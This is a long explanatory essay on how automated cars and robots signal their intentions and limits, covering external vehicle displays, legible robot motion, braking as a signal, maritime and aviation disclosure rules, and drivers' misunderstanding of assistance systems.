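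One paper compared the conclusions of 55 earlier reviews. Those reviews probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 55 independent findings would be.

### Why virtual reality gives better results

According to Tran and colleagues, virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits from external displays, while tests with physical prototypes, or with cars whose driver is hidden, give more mixed results. This is partly because laboratory teams usually record reaction times and errors, whereas teams in real traffic often rely on people's ratings.

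Pedestrians may also fail to notice a display. A participant in a headset study often faces a single car and has little else to look at. In one test in real traffic that de Winter and Dodou cite, pedestrians often didn't notice the display, and in another they looked at the car no more often when it had one. Even in the laboratory, some people overlooked the light band in pilot tests for *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), and the researchers had to brighten it.

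Suppose a display lets people who notice it cross 1.5 seconds sooner, but only one pedestrian in five notices it. The average saving across all pedestrians is then 0.3 seconds, which a small street trial could easily fail to detect.

Participants in experiments also often know what the display means. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood a car's intentions and predicted its behaviour more easily after someone explained its display. Pedestrians on the street get no explanation, although people in experiments seem to get used to new displays after a few encounters.

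### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single display could work for three kinds of road user. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took each role in virtual reality. They crossed a two-lane road on foot, cycled straight on where automated cars were turning right, and drove through a junction where three cars were each supposed to wait for another. The automated cars had either no display or a band of cyan light on all four sides that pulsed when they yielded. Each person went through 18 short scenes, some with bystanders or with someone crossing their path.

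| Average rating | Scale | No display | Light band | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | −3 to 3 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 |
| Understanding | 1 to 5 | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.55 |
| Mental demand | 1 to 20 | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 |

These effects are large by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when an effect is large compared with how much it varies from person to person. If you picked one safety rating with the light and one without at random, the one with the light would be higher about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

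People's behaviour changed less than their ratings. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner when the car had the light, but cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians showed no significant difference. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this better than the cyclists' delay does. In some of the scenes, cyclists looked at the car for longer when it had the light, which may have delayed them.

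The light may have made little difference to when pedestrians crossed because it came on only after the car had stopped. By then pedestrians could tell from the car's movement that it was yielding, and some participants complained that the light came on late. Colley and colleagues recommend turning it on 3 to 5 seconds before the car arrives.

Some automated cars drove past the pedestrians first, but every scene included one that yielded, and the light came on only for cars that yielded, so participants could always trust it. The ratings show that the light reassured people, but not whether it helped them tell which cars would stop. It's also unclear whether people would understand the light without an explanation. According to the paper, nobody explained its meaning, but the appendix shows that participants read that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross".

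An earlier virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou describe, was a better test of judgement because it compared people's responses to cars that stopped and cars that kept going. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. All the displays, from a smile to the word "WALK", made people feel safer in front of cars that were stopping and less safe in front of cars that weren't.

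### When the display is wrong

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested whether people would follow a display that was wrong. Sixty people stood in a room-sized simulator in Leeds and each decided 50 times whether to cross a one-lane road in front of an automated car approaching at 48 km/h. A white light band came on in three quarters of the trials in which the car yielded. It stayed dark when the car didn't yield, except in trials 37 and 50, when it came on.

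The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. Before the first false signal, the other 53 had been on the road in front of a non-yielding car in only about 4 of 636 trials. When the light gave the false signal, 19 of the 53 (36%) were on the road as the car passed, and the virtual car hit some of them.

By that point, they had seen the light come on 18 times in the main trials, and the car had yielded every time. That is much weaker evidence than it feels like, because a signal that fails 15% of the time would still be right 18 times in a row about one time in twenty. In the earlier worked example, stepping out made sense only if the car was more than 99.9% likely to yield. To be reasonably sure of that from experience alone, a pedestrian would need to see about 3,000 correct signals in a row.

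However, the participants had read in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, so some of them were relying on that rather than on experience. They also knew that the car couldn't hurt them.

The light normally came on a second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and a second after for the other half. The researchers expected the early signal to make people more careless, but the two groups did about equally badly at the first failure. At the second failure, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 people in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that an early signal gives people time to check that the car is slowing, though they want to see the result replicated.

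*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes a smaller experiment that seems at first to contradict these findings. Nine people saw a false display in one of twelve virtual crossings. Normally a green figure meant the car would stop and a yellow hand meant it wouldn't. When the display was wrong, all nine waited.

Only four or five participants in the smaller study saw the dangerous version, in which the car displayed a green figure but kept going. If 36% of people would step out in that situation, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of four or five did, so the two experiments are compatible. In both, trust fell sharply after the false display and recovered almost immediately. That quick recovery is worrying, even though nobody in the smaller study was hit, because a display that has failed once in nine crossings is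 too unreliable to trust with your life.

In some experiments, people didn't rely on the display alone. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, participants also considered the car's movement when the display malfunctioned, and they changed their assessment of the display. In Leeds, most people stayed off the road, and some who had stepped out noticed the car's speed and stepped back.

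### Several pedestrians and several cars

Only 43 of the publications in Tran and colleagues' review covered encounters with several pedestrians or several vehicles, which are normal on a busy street.

Suppose Ana wants to cross a two-lane street, and Ben is waiting to cross about 20 m further along. An automated car in the near lane is 40 m from Ana and travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h). It begins braking steadily to stop for Ben, 60 m ahead, and its display shows that it is yielding. The display is accurate, and Ana can see the car slowing down. But when the car reaches her, it will still be travelling at

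*√(12² − 2 × 1.2 × 40) = 6.9 m/s*

or about 25 km/h. If Ana takes the signal as meant for her and steps out, she depends on the car to detect her and brake harder. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a signal may be for someone else. It might also help if the display showed where the car was going to stop.

Suppose the car does stop for Ana, while a human-driven van and an automated car without a display approach in the far lane. The first car's signal covers only its own lane. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that automated cars could synchronise their signals and yielding, and that a projected crossing could span both lanes to show how much of the road the signal covers. This could work if every approaching vehicle were connected and had confirmed that it would stop. With the van in the far lane,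 a crossing projected over both lanes would signal Ana to cross without any information about whether the van will stop.

The automated car in the far lane shows Ana no signal. She can't tell whether it has no display, has a broken one or isn't going to yield. As with marker lamps, what she should infer depends on how common displays are. For every 12 cars in the main Leeds trials, 8 yielded and 6 of those signalled it, so only 2 of the 6 cars without a signal yielded (33%). If only one in ten yielding cars had signalled, 64% of the cars without a signal would have yielded, almost the same as the 67% of all cars that did. Ana can therefore ignore the lack of a signal while displays are rare. As displays spread, pedestrians may learn to wait for a signal even when a human driver has slowed to let them cross.

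A car could also turn on its display only when its software predicts a conflict, for instance because the pedestrian and the car are both about to wait. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested such a display in virtual reality in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*. People crossed more efficiently and were less distracted than with a display that came on at a fixed distance, and they crossed just as safely. The drawback is that a blank display could mean either that the software predicts no conflict or that it hasn't detected the pedestrian.

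### Are displays necessary?

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external displays and five in favour. The two sides mainly disagree about whether pedestrians lose anything important when a vehicle has no driver. Critics point out that eye contact and gestures are rare in traffic, that glare or darkness often hides the driver, and that people hardly change how they walk when the driver's seat is empty. Supporters cite research finding that eye contact does matter, and argue that unclear vehicle movements cause a large share of pedestrian accidents.

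Both sides could be right. If people used movement alone to settle who goes first in, say, 98% of crossings, gestures would look unimportant in any traffic survey, but the other 2% could still include many of the dangerous encounters.

Critics also object that there are too many designs (70 by mid-2019) and no standard. They add that displays can distract people, confuse them or make them careless. The lack of a standard seems more a reason to agree on one than to give up on displays. Overreliance is a harder problem, because the more reliable a display is, the less reason people have to check it.

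Supporters of displays argue that an automated car has explicit plans it could share, while a human driver has few ways to show an intention to keep going or slow down. The car could also show its driving mode or whether it has detected someone. Supporters add that people in experiments like having a display. This is their weakest argument, since people in Leeds also felt safer with the light until it failed.

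Tran and colleagues think it is more useful to ask when, for whom, and in what form displays help. They expect displays to matter most where a car's movement is ambiguous. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* cites a similar conclusion by Schieben and colleagues, that displays are useful only where there are no traffic lights or marked crossings.

The family at the kerb met their self-driving car in a place like this. A message that the car was waiting for them might have ended the 11-second standoff. But the car began to move as they stepped out, so the same message could have made things worse unless the software had also kept the car still.

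Robotaxi companies have mostly used displays for purposes other than showing what the car will do. According to Tran and colleagues, whose account runs to 2025, Waymo began in 2020 with a roof dome that showed identifiers so that passengers could find their car. By 2023 the dome could also warn of people crossing or getting in and out, and tell cyclists that a door was about to open. Zoox used coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai relied mainly on the car's movement, with no widely used displays on public record. Navya and Drive.ai had experimented with text, symbols and emoji.

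Waymo's low crash rate suggests that a car doesn't need an elaborate display to avoid collisions. It provides little evidence about whether a clear yielding signal would make pedestrians hesitate less at the kerb, because crash reports don't record people who wait, start to cross and step back.

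## Can a machine's movement show its intentions and its limits?

Movement can show what a machine will do next, and pedestrians rely on it heavily. Movement is much worse at showing what a machine can't do. A robot arm can show that a cup is too heavy for it, but a car can't signal that its software hasn't detected a pedestrian.

### Predictable and legible movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. Predictable movement matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

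A movement that is predictable may not be the one that best shows the machine's goal. If a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together, the predictable path is a straight line, but for much of the way that line could lead to either cup. If the arm swings out on the side away from the other cup, an onlooker can identify the goal sooner, although someone who already knew the goal would find the detour odd.

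Dragan and colleagues assumed that observers expect machines to move efficiently. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, restate the resulting rule. Every path has a cost, such as distance or effort, and the observer works out how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each possible goal:

*detour = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to the goal − cheapest cost to the goal from the start*

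*probability of a goal = prior × e^(−detour) ÷ sum of prior × e^(−detour) over all possible goals*

The prior is the probability that the observer gave the goal before the machine moved, and *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose a machine has two equally likely goals, and the direct path to each has a cost of 10. If it takes the direct path to its true goal, then after a cost of 5 the lowest remaining cost is 5 to that goal and 5.8 to the other. The detour, meaning the total cost beyond 10, is 0 for the true goal and 0.8 for the other, so an observer gives the true goal a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. If the machine takes an exaggerated path instead, then after a cost of 5.5 the remaining costs are 5 and 7. The detours are 0.5 and 2.5, and the probability rises to 88%.

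A legibility score summarises the whole movement and gives most weight to its early part:

*legibility = ∫ p(t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt*

Here *p(t)* is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal at time *t*, *T* is the duration of the movement, and both integrals run from 0 to *T*. If the observer stays at 50% until halfway through the movement and is then certain of the true goal, the score is 0.63. If the observer becomes certain a quarter of the way through instead, the score is 0.78.

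Dragan and colleagues tested legibility by showing people the first part of recorded reaching movements and asking them to guess the goal and rate their confidence, as Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. The experiments supported the models and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

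### What clarity costs

The exaggerated path in the example totals 10.5 instead of 10, so it is 5% less efficient, but it raises certainty halfway through by 19 percentage points. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot whose movement showed users which goal it had inferred from their commands. Tasks took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), but users put in 27% less effort because they could hand over control earlier.

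The rule does not limit exaggeration, because the cost so far adds equally to every goal's detour and cancels out when the observer compares them. If the arm reached a point at a cost of 10.5, with remaining costs of 5 to one goal and 9 to the other, the calculated probability of the first goal would be 98%, even though the whole movement would cost 15.5 and a real onlooker might well conclude that the arm was broken.

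In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how surprising a robot's movement could be. Within that limit, exaggerating the movement made the robot's goal easier to identify, but beyond it people became confused and lost confidence. The right limit presumably depends on the audience, since someone who works beside a robot every day will get used to how it moves.

### Where it is going, or how it will pass

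A person walking towards a robot in a corridor already knows roughly where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a corridor 2 m wide while a robot came the other way at up to 0.33 m/s. All five versions of the robot used the same planning method but differed in what their movements emphasised.

The table shows how long before their closest approach the two were on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart, and how much of the avoidance the robot did.

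| What the movement emphasised | Time before closest approach (s) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

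The robot that emphasised its destination did worst because the most efficient route to the end of a corridor runs straight down the middle. That route is predictable and legible, but the person can't tell from it how to get past the robot.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the longer times as people understanding the robot's intention sooner. This is plausible, but a robot that steers to one side also makes room, so the times would be longer even if the person ignored its movement. When the researchers asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The random-side robot is the best test of clarity alone, because it committed to a side without accommodating the person. It cleared the way about 0.9 seconds earlier than the robot that emphasised nothing, but people rated the two as equally competent. Their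 ratings seem to have depended more on whether the robot accommodated them than on whether it made its intention clear.

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. The two adaptive versions still cleared the way earlier than the version that emphasised nothing, although people no longer rated them differently. Moving aside helps people who are barely watching the robot, which is an advantage over a text display.

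### Early braking and stopping short

Movement is also the main signal between cars and pedestrians. *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles* (Madigan, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulator experiment with 38 people at a crossroads. Their decisions to cross depended most on whether the car was yielding, ahead of whether there was a zebra crossing. A light on the car had the most effect when there was no zebra crossing. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the pedestrians observed meeting a seemingly driverless car on real streets crossed in front of it, although it gave no explicit signals.

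A car can make its yielding clearer by braking earlier. Tian, Tzigieras, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, found that early braking led pedestrians to cross sooner and to judge more accurately whether the car would yield. In the human data from *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), people also started crossing earlier when a car approaching at the same speed braked earlier and stopped further from the crossing. Because the braking and stopping points changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping further away.

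*Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021) reviews an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues in which people set off sooner when the car braked hard and early than when it braked steadily.

A car travelling at 12 m/s with 48 m to stop for a pedestrian could brake steadily at 1.5 m/s² and stop in 8 seconds. If it instead brakes at 3 m/s² for the first 2 seconds, it slows to 6 m/s in that time, compared with 9 m/s under steady braking. It can then brake gently over the remaining 30 m, but the whole stop takes 12 seconds. Its passengers lose 4 seconds unless the pedestrian crosses soon enough for the car to avoid stopping fully. The driver behind must also react to braking that is twice as hard, and a line of cars on string-unstable cruise control would amplify that braking from one car to the next.

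Gentle braking may fail as a signal because people don't notice it. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, reviewed by Sripada and colleagues, most people could tell that a nearby car was slowing from 15 km/h but not that a more distant one was slowing from 40 km/h. Braking harder at the start should make the change easier to detect.

Braking can signal that a car is yielding while also making it less dangerous, whereas a display that wrongly signals yielding leaves the car as dangerous as before. A car that has slowed from 12 to 6 m/s needs only a quarter of the distance to stop, whatever its software does next.

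Slowing is an unreliable sign that a car will yield. Tian and colleagues found that pedestrians tended to take a low speed as a sign of yielding whether or not the car was going to yield. Turning makes this worse because cars have to slow down for it anyway, as Harkin points out in a dissertation on turning automated vehicles. Yet in *What to rely on*, a laboratory experiment with videos of turning cars, people based their decisions to cross mainly on the car's distance and how it was moving. A car that slows for a corner can therefore lead someone to step out when it is not going to yield.

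### Moving sideways

A car can also signal by shifting within its lane. Sripada and colleagues cite a field study in which drivers had to show a pedestrian, through their driving alone, that they weren't going to stop. Most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

Sripada and colleagues then tested such shifts online with 1,104 people, who watched animations of a car approaching at 39 km/h and held down a key while they felt safe to cross. For half of them, the car moved towards the pedestrian when it was going to yield and away when it wasn't, and for the other half the movements were reversed. Moving towards the pedestrian to yield worked better, and the further the car moved (up to 1.2 m), the more people felt safe to cross.

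The sideways shift had little effect when the car wasn't going to stop, which is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Even after 56 videos, each followed by a question about how intuitive the car's behaviour was, only about 34% of people could explain what the shift meant, and 10% thought the car or driver had a problem. In a pilot without those questions, 7% understood it. These results make it hard to argue that the signal would work on the street without training, although people can respond to a movement without being able to explain it.

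### Signals to other drivers

Human drivers often announce a lane change by adjusting their speed and position before they turn the wheel. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested an automated car that had to swap lanes with a human driver before the road ended. Its planner maximised

*α × the car's own reward + (1 − α) × the human driver's reward*

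so a car with α = 1 ignored the other driver's goal. In a simulation with 21 people, the human driver completed the merge significantly sooner when α was 0.6 than when it was 1. As in the corridor, we can't tell how much of this came from a clearer intention and how much from more room. The participants also watched the road from above and steered with a keyboard.

There is less research on drivers than on pedestrians. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that developers mostly test new planning software with simulated drivers, whose behaviour comes from recordings or simplified models. The study that introduced one of the most influential planners had only eight human participants. A planner that assumes drivers will understand its movements can easily pass a simulated test if the simulated drivers'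 responses match that assumption.

### When the observer differs from the model

The legibility calculation assumes an observer who knows the possible goals, measures cost as the machine does and watches closely. Goyal and colleagues divide the costs by a number that represents inattention. If that number is 4, the probabilities in the two-path example fall from 69% and 88% to 55% and 62%. The exaggerated path still helps, but the observer is far from certain.

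The observer's prior expectations matter even more. If an attentive observer starts out 90% sure of the wrong goal, the direct path raises the probability they assign to the true goal to only 20%, and the exaggerated path raises it to 45%. A pedestrian who is used to a company's cars always giving way could start with this kind of wrong expectation. An observer's idea of efficient movement may also differ from the machine's, which is one reason a cautious stop can puzzle the driver behind.

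When several people are watching, a movement that is clear to one can mislead another. For example, a car might shift 1.2 m to the right to show that it will yield while pedestrians wait on opposite kerbs. The person on the right would see it come closer, which would mean that it is stopping, but the person on the left would see it move away, which would mean that it isn't. A driver behind might think it is pulling over to park.

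Yammanuru and colleagues developed a planner for several observers who can each see only part of a path. It can deliberately mislead some of them, for example by first heading for a decoy goal. The mathematics for concealing a goal is almost the same as for revealing it, since their basic concealment score is one minus the legibility score. A company that can calculate how to make it obvious that its car will yield could use similar methods to make the car look as if it won't, and so discourage people from stepping out.

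### Showing what a machine cannot do

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, wanted a robot's failure to show both what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. If a robot tries to lift a cup that is too heavy and stops with its hand on the cup, an observer learns very little about either. Their robot keeps its hand on the cup and moves the rest of its body the way the hand would have moved in a successful lift, so its elbow rises while the cup stays on the table.

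The planner chooses movements of the elbow, shoulder and base that best imitate the missing movement of the hand. For each of these points,

*similarity = distance the point moves × distance the hand should have moved × (cos θ)^k*

where *θ* is the angle between the two movements and *k* sets how much direction matters compared with size. Say the hand should have risen 10 cm. Moving the elbow 8 cm straight up scores 80 for any *k*. Moving it 12 cm at an angle of 45° scores 85 if *k* is 1 but only 42 if *k* is 3, the value the researchers used. The planner also favours smooth movement and avoids collisions. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly and repeats this twice, because people in earlier tests found this clearest.

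The main test used videos of a simulated robot failing at five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet. Half of the 120 participants saw the new movements, and the rest saw the robot repeat the action that had failed. Participants ranked four possible goals, and 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked five possible causes of the failure. The correct cause had an average rank of 2.0 among those who saw the new movements and 3.0 among the others. One of the other causes listed, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also close to the truth.

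People also rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although it failed at the same tasks. The higher ratings may be reasonable, since a robot is easier to help if you know what it needs. But Kwon and colleagues didn't test whether people could then predict what else the robot could or couldn't do, so the extra trust may not have matched its actual abilities.

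Cars have more trouble showing their limits this way. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, put 26 people on a virtual street at night, where an approaching car always stopped for them. Some cars braked smoothly and displayed either 90% or 20% confidence that a pedestrian wanted to cross. Others showed it by braking unevenly. At low confidence, these cars slowed from 11 to 2 m/s, sped up to 7 m/s and then stopped.

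In interviews, only seven people described the uneven braking as uncertainty or hesitation. Three thought the system had made an error, and three thought the car had changed its mind. The signal could also be dangerous, because pedestrians tend to read a low speed as yielding, and some might step out when the car is moving at 2 m/s, just before it speeds up.

On average, people rated the smoothly braking cars as more certain than the unevenly braking ones, even when the display showed 20%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the steady braking was responsible. The display may also have contributed, since only the smoothly braking cars had it and it also read "Pedestrian Detected". If Luo and colleagues are right, smooth driving can outweigh an explicit warning that the car is unsure.

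The corridor robot shows that a machine's movement can suggest broader ability than it has. Its average competence rating ranged from 4.6 to 5.8 depending on how it moved, and the higher ratings fairly reflected how well it passed people. But it located them through a motion-capture system that tracked markers on their helmets, so it presumably couldn't have avoided a visitor without a helmet, and nothing in the way it moved would have warned the visitor of this.

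Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express failures of perception. A machine can signal only the limits that its software detects. A car can slow down when its software detects uncertainty about a construction zone, as Waymo's updated cars were meant to do. But if the software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts the car to slow down, and its steady approach may look like good driving to a road worker.

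## What should a machine disclose about its abilities, and to whom?

People can't tell from a car's movement that its software misreads closed lanes, but the manufacturer may know and could tell them. What it should disclose depends on what they can do with the information. A stranger nearby mostly needs to know what the machine can't do for them at that moment, while a regulator needs enough detail to check the manufacturer's claims. Users need a level of detail between these two, and many of them misunderstand their own cars.

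### Two seconds or two months

A pedestrian at the kerb may have two seconds to decide whether to cross, wait or step back. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m, and someone who reads 240 words a minute can read eight words. A crash rate averaged over millions of miles doesn't help the pedestrian decide.

A regulator can take two months to decide and has more options, such as restricting where a fleet drives. It can use a crash rate if it also knows the mileage and which software the cars were running.

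| Audience | Time to decide | Information it can use | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing strangers | Seconds | Who is driving, and any fault that stops the machine giving way | Wait or leave more room |
| Users | Seconds on the road, longer beforehand | Current mode, present faults, operating conditions | Supervise, take over or leave the system off |
| Emergency crews | Minutes | Whether the machine might move, how to disable it, whom to contact | Secure it or move it |
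| Regulators | Weeks or months | Operating conditions, past performance, software changes | Restrict, recall or ban it |

Different audiences may need different information about the same fault. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, road workers could have used a warning that cones might not stop the cars. Police officers needed a way to reach someone who could stop them. The regulator needed dates, places, software versions and the distance the fleet had driven near roadworks.

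### Lights for a ship that can't give way

Ships have long disclosed to strangers when they cannot manoeuvre normally. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel is "not under command" if an exceptional circumstance, such as a steering failure, leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. It is "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" if the cause is its work, such as laying a cable.

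According to My Sailing Course's *Rule 27*, a vessel not under command shows two red lights, one above the other, or two balls by day. A vessel restricted in its ability to maneuver shows a white light between two red ones, or a diamond between two balls by day.

These signals warn an approaching crew not to rely on the other vessel to keep clear, but they give almost no other detail, such as whether the engine or the rudder has failed. The crew also knows what to do, because the regulations normally require a ship under engine power to keep out of the way of both kinds of vessel. Professional watchkeepers learn the signals in training and often have minutes to respond. Pedestrians have neither the training nor the time, so the success of these lights at sea doesn't show that similar ones would work on cars.

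My Sailing Course adds that these are not distress signals. A crew that needs rescuing must send a different signal, because rescuers have to act differently from passing ships. Most vessels under 12 m are exempt from Rule 27, so a small boat without the lights may still be unable to manoeuvre.

The lights are easy to fake because the crew decides whether to show them. Suppose one ship in 100 can't manoeuvre, and 5% of the others show the lights to gain priority. Then only about 17% of the ships showing the lights would be unable to manoeuvre. The threat of blame after a collision presumably helps to deter crews from faking them.

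### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in 2032. In the meantime, IMO plans to collect evidence on what to change, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

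For navigation, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* relies on the existing collision regulations, so an autonomous ship that can't manoeuvre should show the same two red lights as any other ship. By day the signal is two balls, and a ship with nobody aboard will need some mechanism to hoist them. The code gives autonomous ships no priority over conventional ones, so a company can't expect others to make way just because software is steering. This seems right, because a company whose ships always had priority would have less reason to build ones that can give way.

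A ship that can no longer stay within its operating limits should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned in advance. The code's provision on notification covers the ship's crew and remote operators, but not nearby ships. If the ship can't steer, the red lights required by Rule 27 warn nearby ships. But a ship that has lost contact with its operators and continues slowly under its own software can still manoeuvre, so Rule 27 doesn't require it to show a signal, although another captain might want to leave it more room.

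That captain could call by radio, but the software may not understand the call. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which relied on a February draft of the code, reports that most autonomous navigation systems can't evaluate sound signals or radio calls and that the code did not yet require them to. The final code expects remote operators to be able to communicate through the ship, but they can't if their link to it has failed.

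Under the code, inspectors get more information. Each ship's certificate comes with a record of the ship's environmental, geographical and operational limits, what triggers each fallback state, and how the ship will respond. The ship should keep logs, including those of automated decisions, for at least 30 days and make them available to the authorities on request. A major software update can require a new survey.

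### What emergency crews need

IMO also says that during and after a fire, the ship and its remote operators should be able to communicate with outside firefighters and send them relevant information. Anyone who boards should receive fire safety instructions, and the extinguishing system should give a warning before it activates. The warning matters because some gases that put out fires can suffocate people.

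A firefighter who finds a driverless taxi blocking a street needs to know whether it might start moving and how to get it out of the way. California requires companies to give emergency services a plan for such encounters. The plan must explain how to tell whether the automation is on, how to disable it if possible, how to move the car and how to reach a remote operator.

A newer California law, Assembly Bill 1777, added duties enforceable from July 2026. Companies must provide an emergency phone line, and when an official electronically marks out an emergency area, they have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. A firefighter then doesn't need to know what the cars can detect, because the company has to keep them away.

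Both measures depend on the company responding promptly. If dozens of crews called about stopped cars during one emergency, their calls could back up, as requests to Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Aircraft codes and novice plates

Aircraft disclose their abilities mainly to air traffic controllers. Before a flight, the operator files a plan with letter codes for the equipment on board and what the aircraft is approved to do. A "W", for example, means it is approved for reduced vertical separation. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, controllers usually keep such aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, which is safe only if the aircraft hold their height accurately. Aircraft without approval generally need 2,000 feet.

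National authorities grant the approval, and monitoring agencies check how well aircraft hold their height, so the code is harder to fake than a ship's lights. The code can still become out of date during the flight, so a pilot whose equipment fails must tell the controller, who can then increase the separation.

Air traffic controllers use the codes to keep aircraft apart, so other pilots don't have to interpret them. Streets have no such controller. Cars could send one another similar information by radio, but few have the equipment.

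Learner and novice plates are closer to the kind of disclosure a stranger on the road could use. They disclose inexperience, which is only a rough guide to competence, since some new drivers are safer than some experienced ones.

The best evidence that labels for novice drivers reduce crashes comes from New Jersey, which in 2010 began requiring drivers under 21 with a learner's permit or probationary licence to display red decals on their number plates. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia compared probationary drivers with drivers aged 21 to 24 and found that the probationary drivers' police-reported crashes fell by about 9% in the first year. A two-year follow-up found a similar reduction.

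It isn't clear that other drivers were responsible for the drop. Police citations for breaking the young drivers' licence restrictions rose 14% in the first year, so the decals may have worked partly by helping officers enforce limits on night driving and passengers. The young drivers may also have been more careful because they knew officers could identify them. The evidence comes from only one state, and many other places introduced plates along with wider licensing reforms, which makes the effect of the plates hard to isolate.

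For automated vehicles, the New Jersey result suggests linking a visible mark to a rule that someone can enforce. An officer who sees a driverless Waymo on a Californian freeway doesn't have to judge how well it drives, because the state has barred it from freeways.

### What drivers misunderstand about driver assistance

Owners have more time than strangers to learn about a system, but they often don't understand it any better. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Owning a car with such a system made no difference to knowledge in the two studies that checked. In one survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% of people wrongly thought they could take their hands off the wheel while using it.

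People in the Autopilot survey did better on questions about the need to monitor the system, scoring an average of 3.87 out of 5. Many drivers may therefore know that they have to watch the road without knowing what to watch for. Telling them that the car may miss a pedestrian in the dark could help with that, whereas a warning to "stay alert" won't.

Drivers' confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge. In a survey of 369 Canadian drivers, those who thought they understood their systems trusted them more, but scores on a test of that understanding were not linked to trust. Drivers also misjudge their own attention. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people using automation rated their awareness higher than those driving manually, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. Asking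 drivers whether a display keeps them informed is therefore a weak test of whether it does.

Explicit warnings don't reliably solve the problem either. Tesla warned testers of an early version of Full Self-Driving that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of that version or the more mature Autopilot. Twenty-two described relying too much on Autopilot, and some drivers had even put weights on the steering wheel to defeat its check for hands. Overreliance did not emerge as a theme for the test version, and 25 people said the test version increased their workload because they had to watch it constantly.

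The test version's frequent mistakes may have been a more effective warning than Tesla's message. But drivers had used it for only about 8 months on average, compared with 27 months for Autopilot, and Tesla had chosen some of them for their high safety scores. If the mistakes kept them alert, these drivers would probably pay less attention as the software improved.

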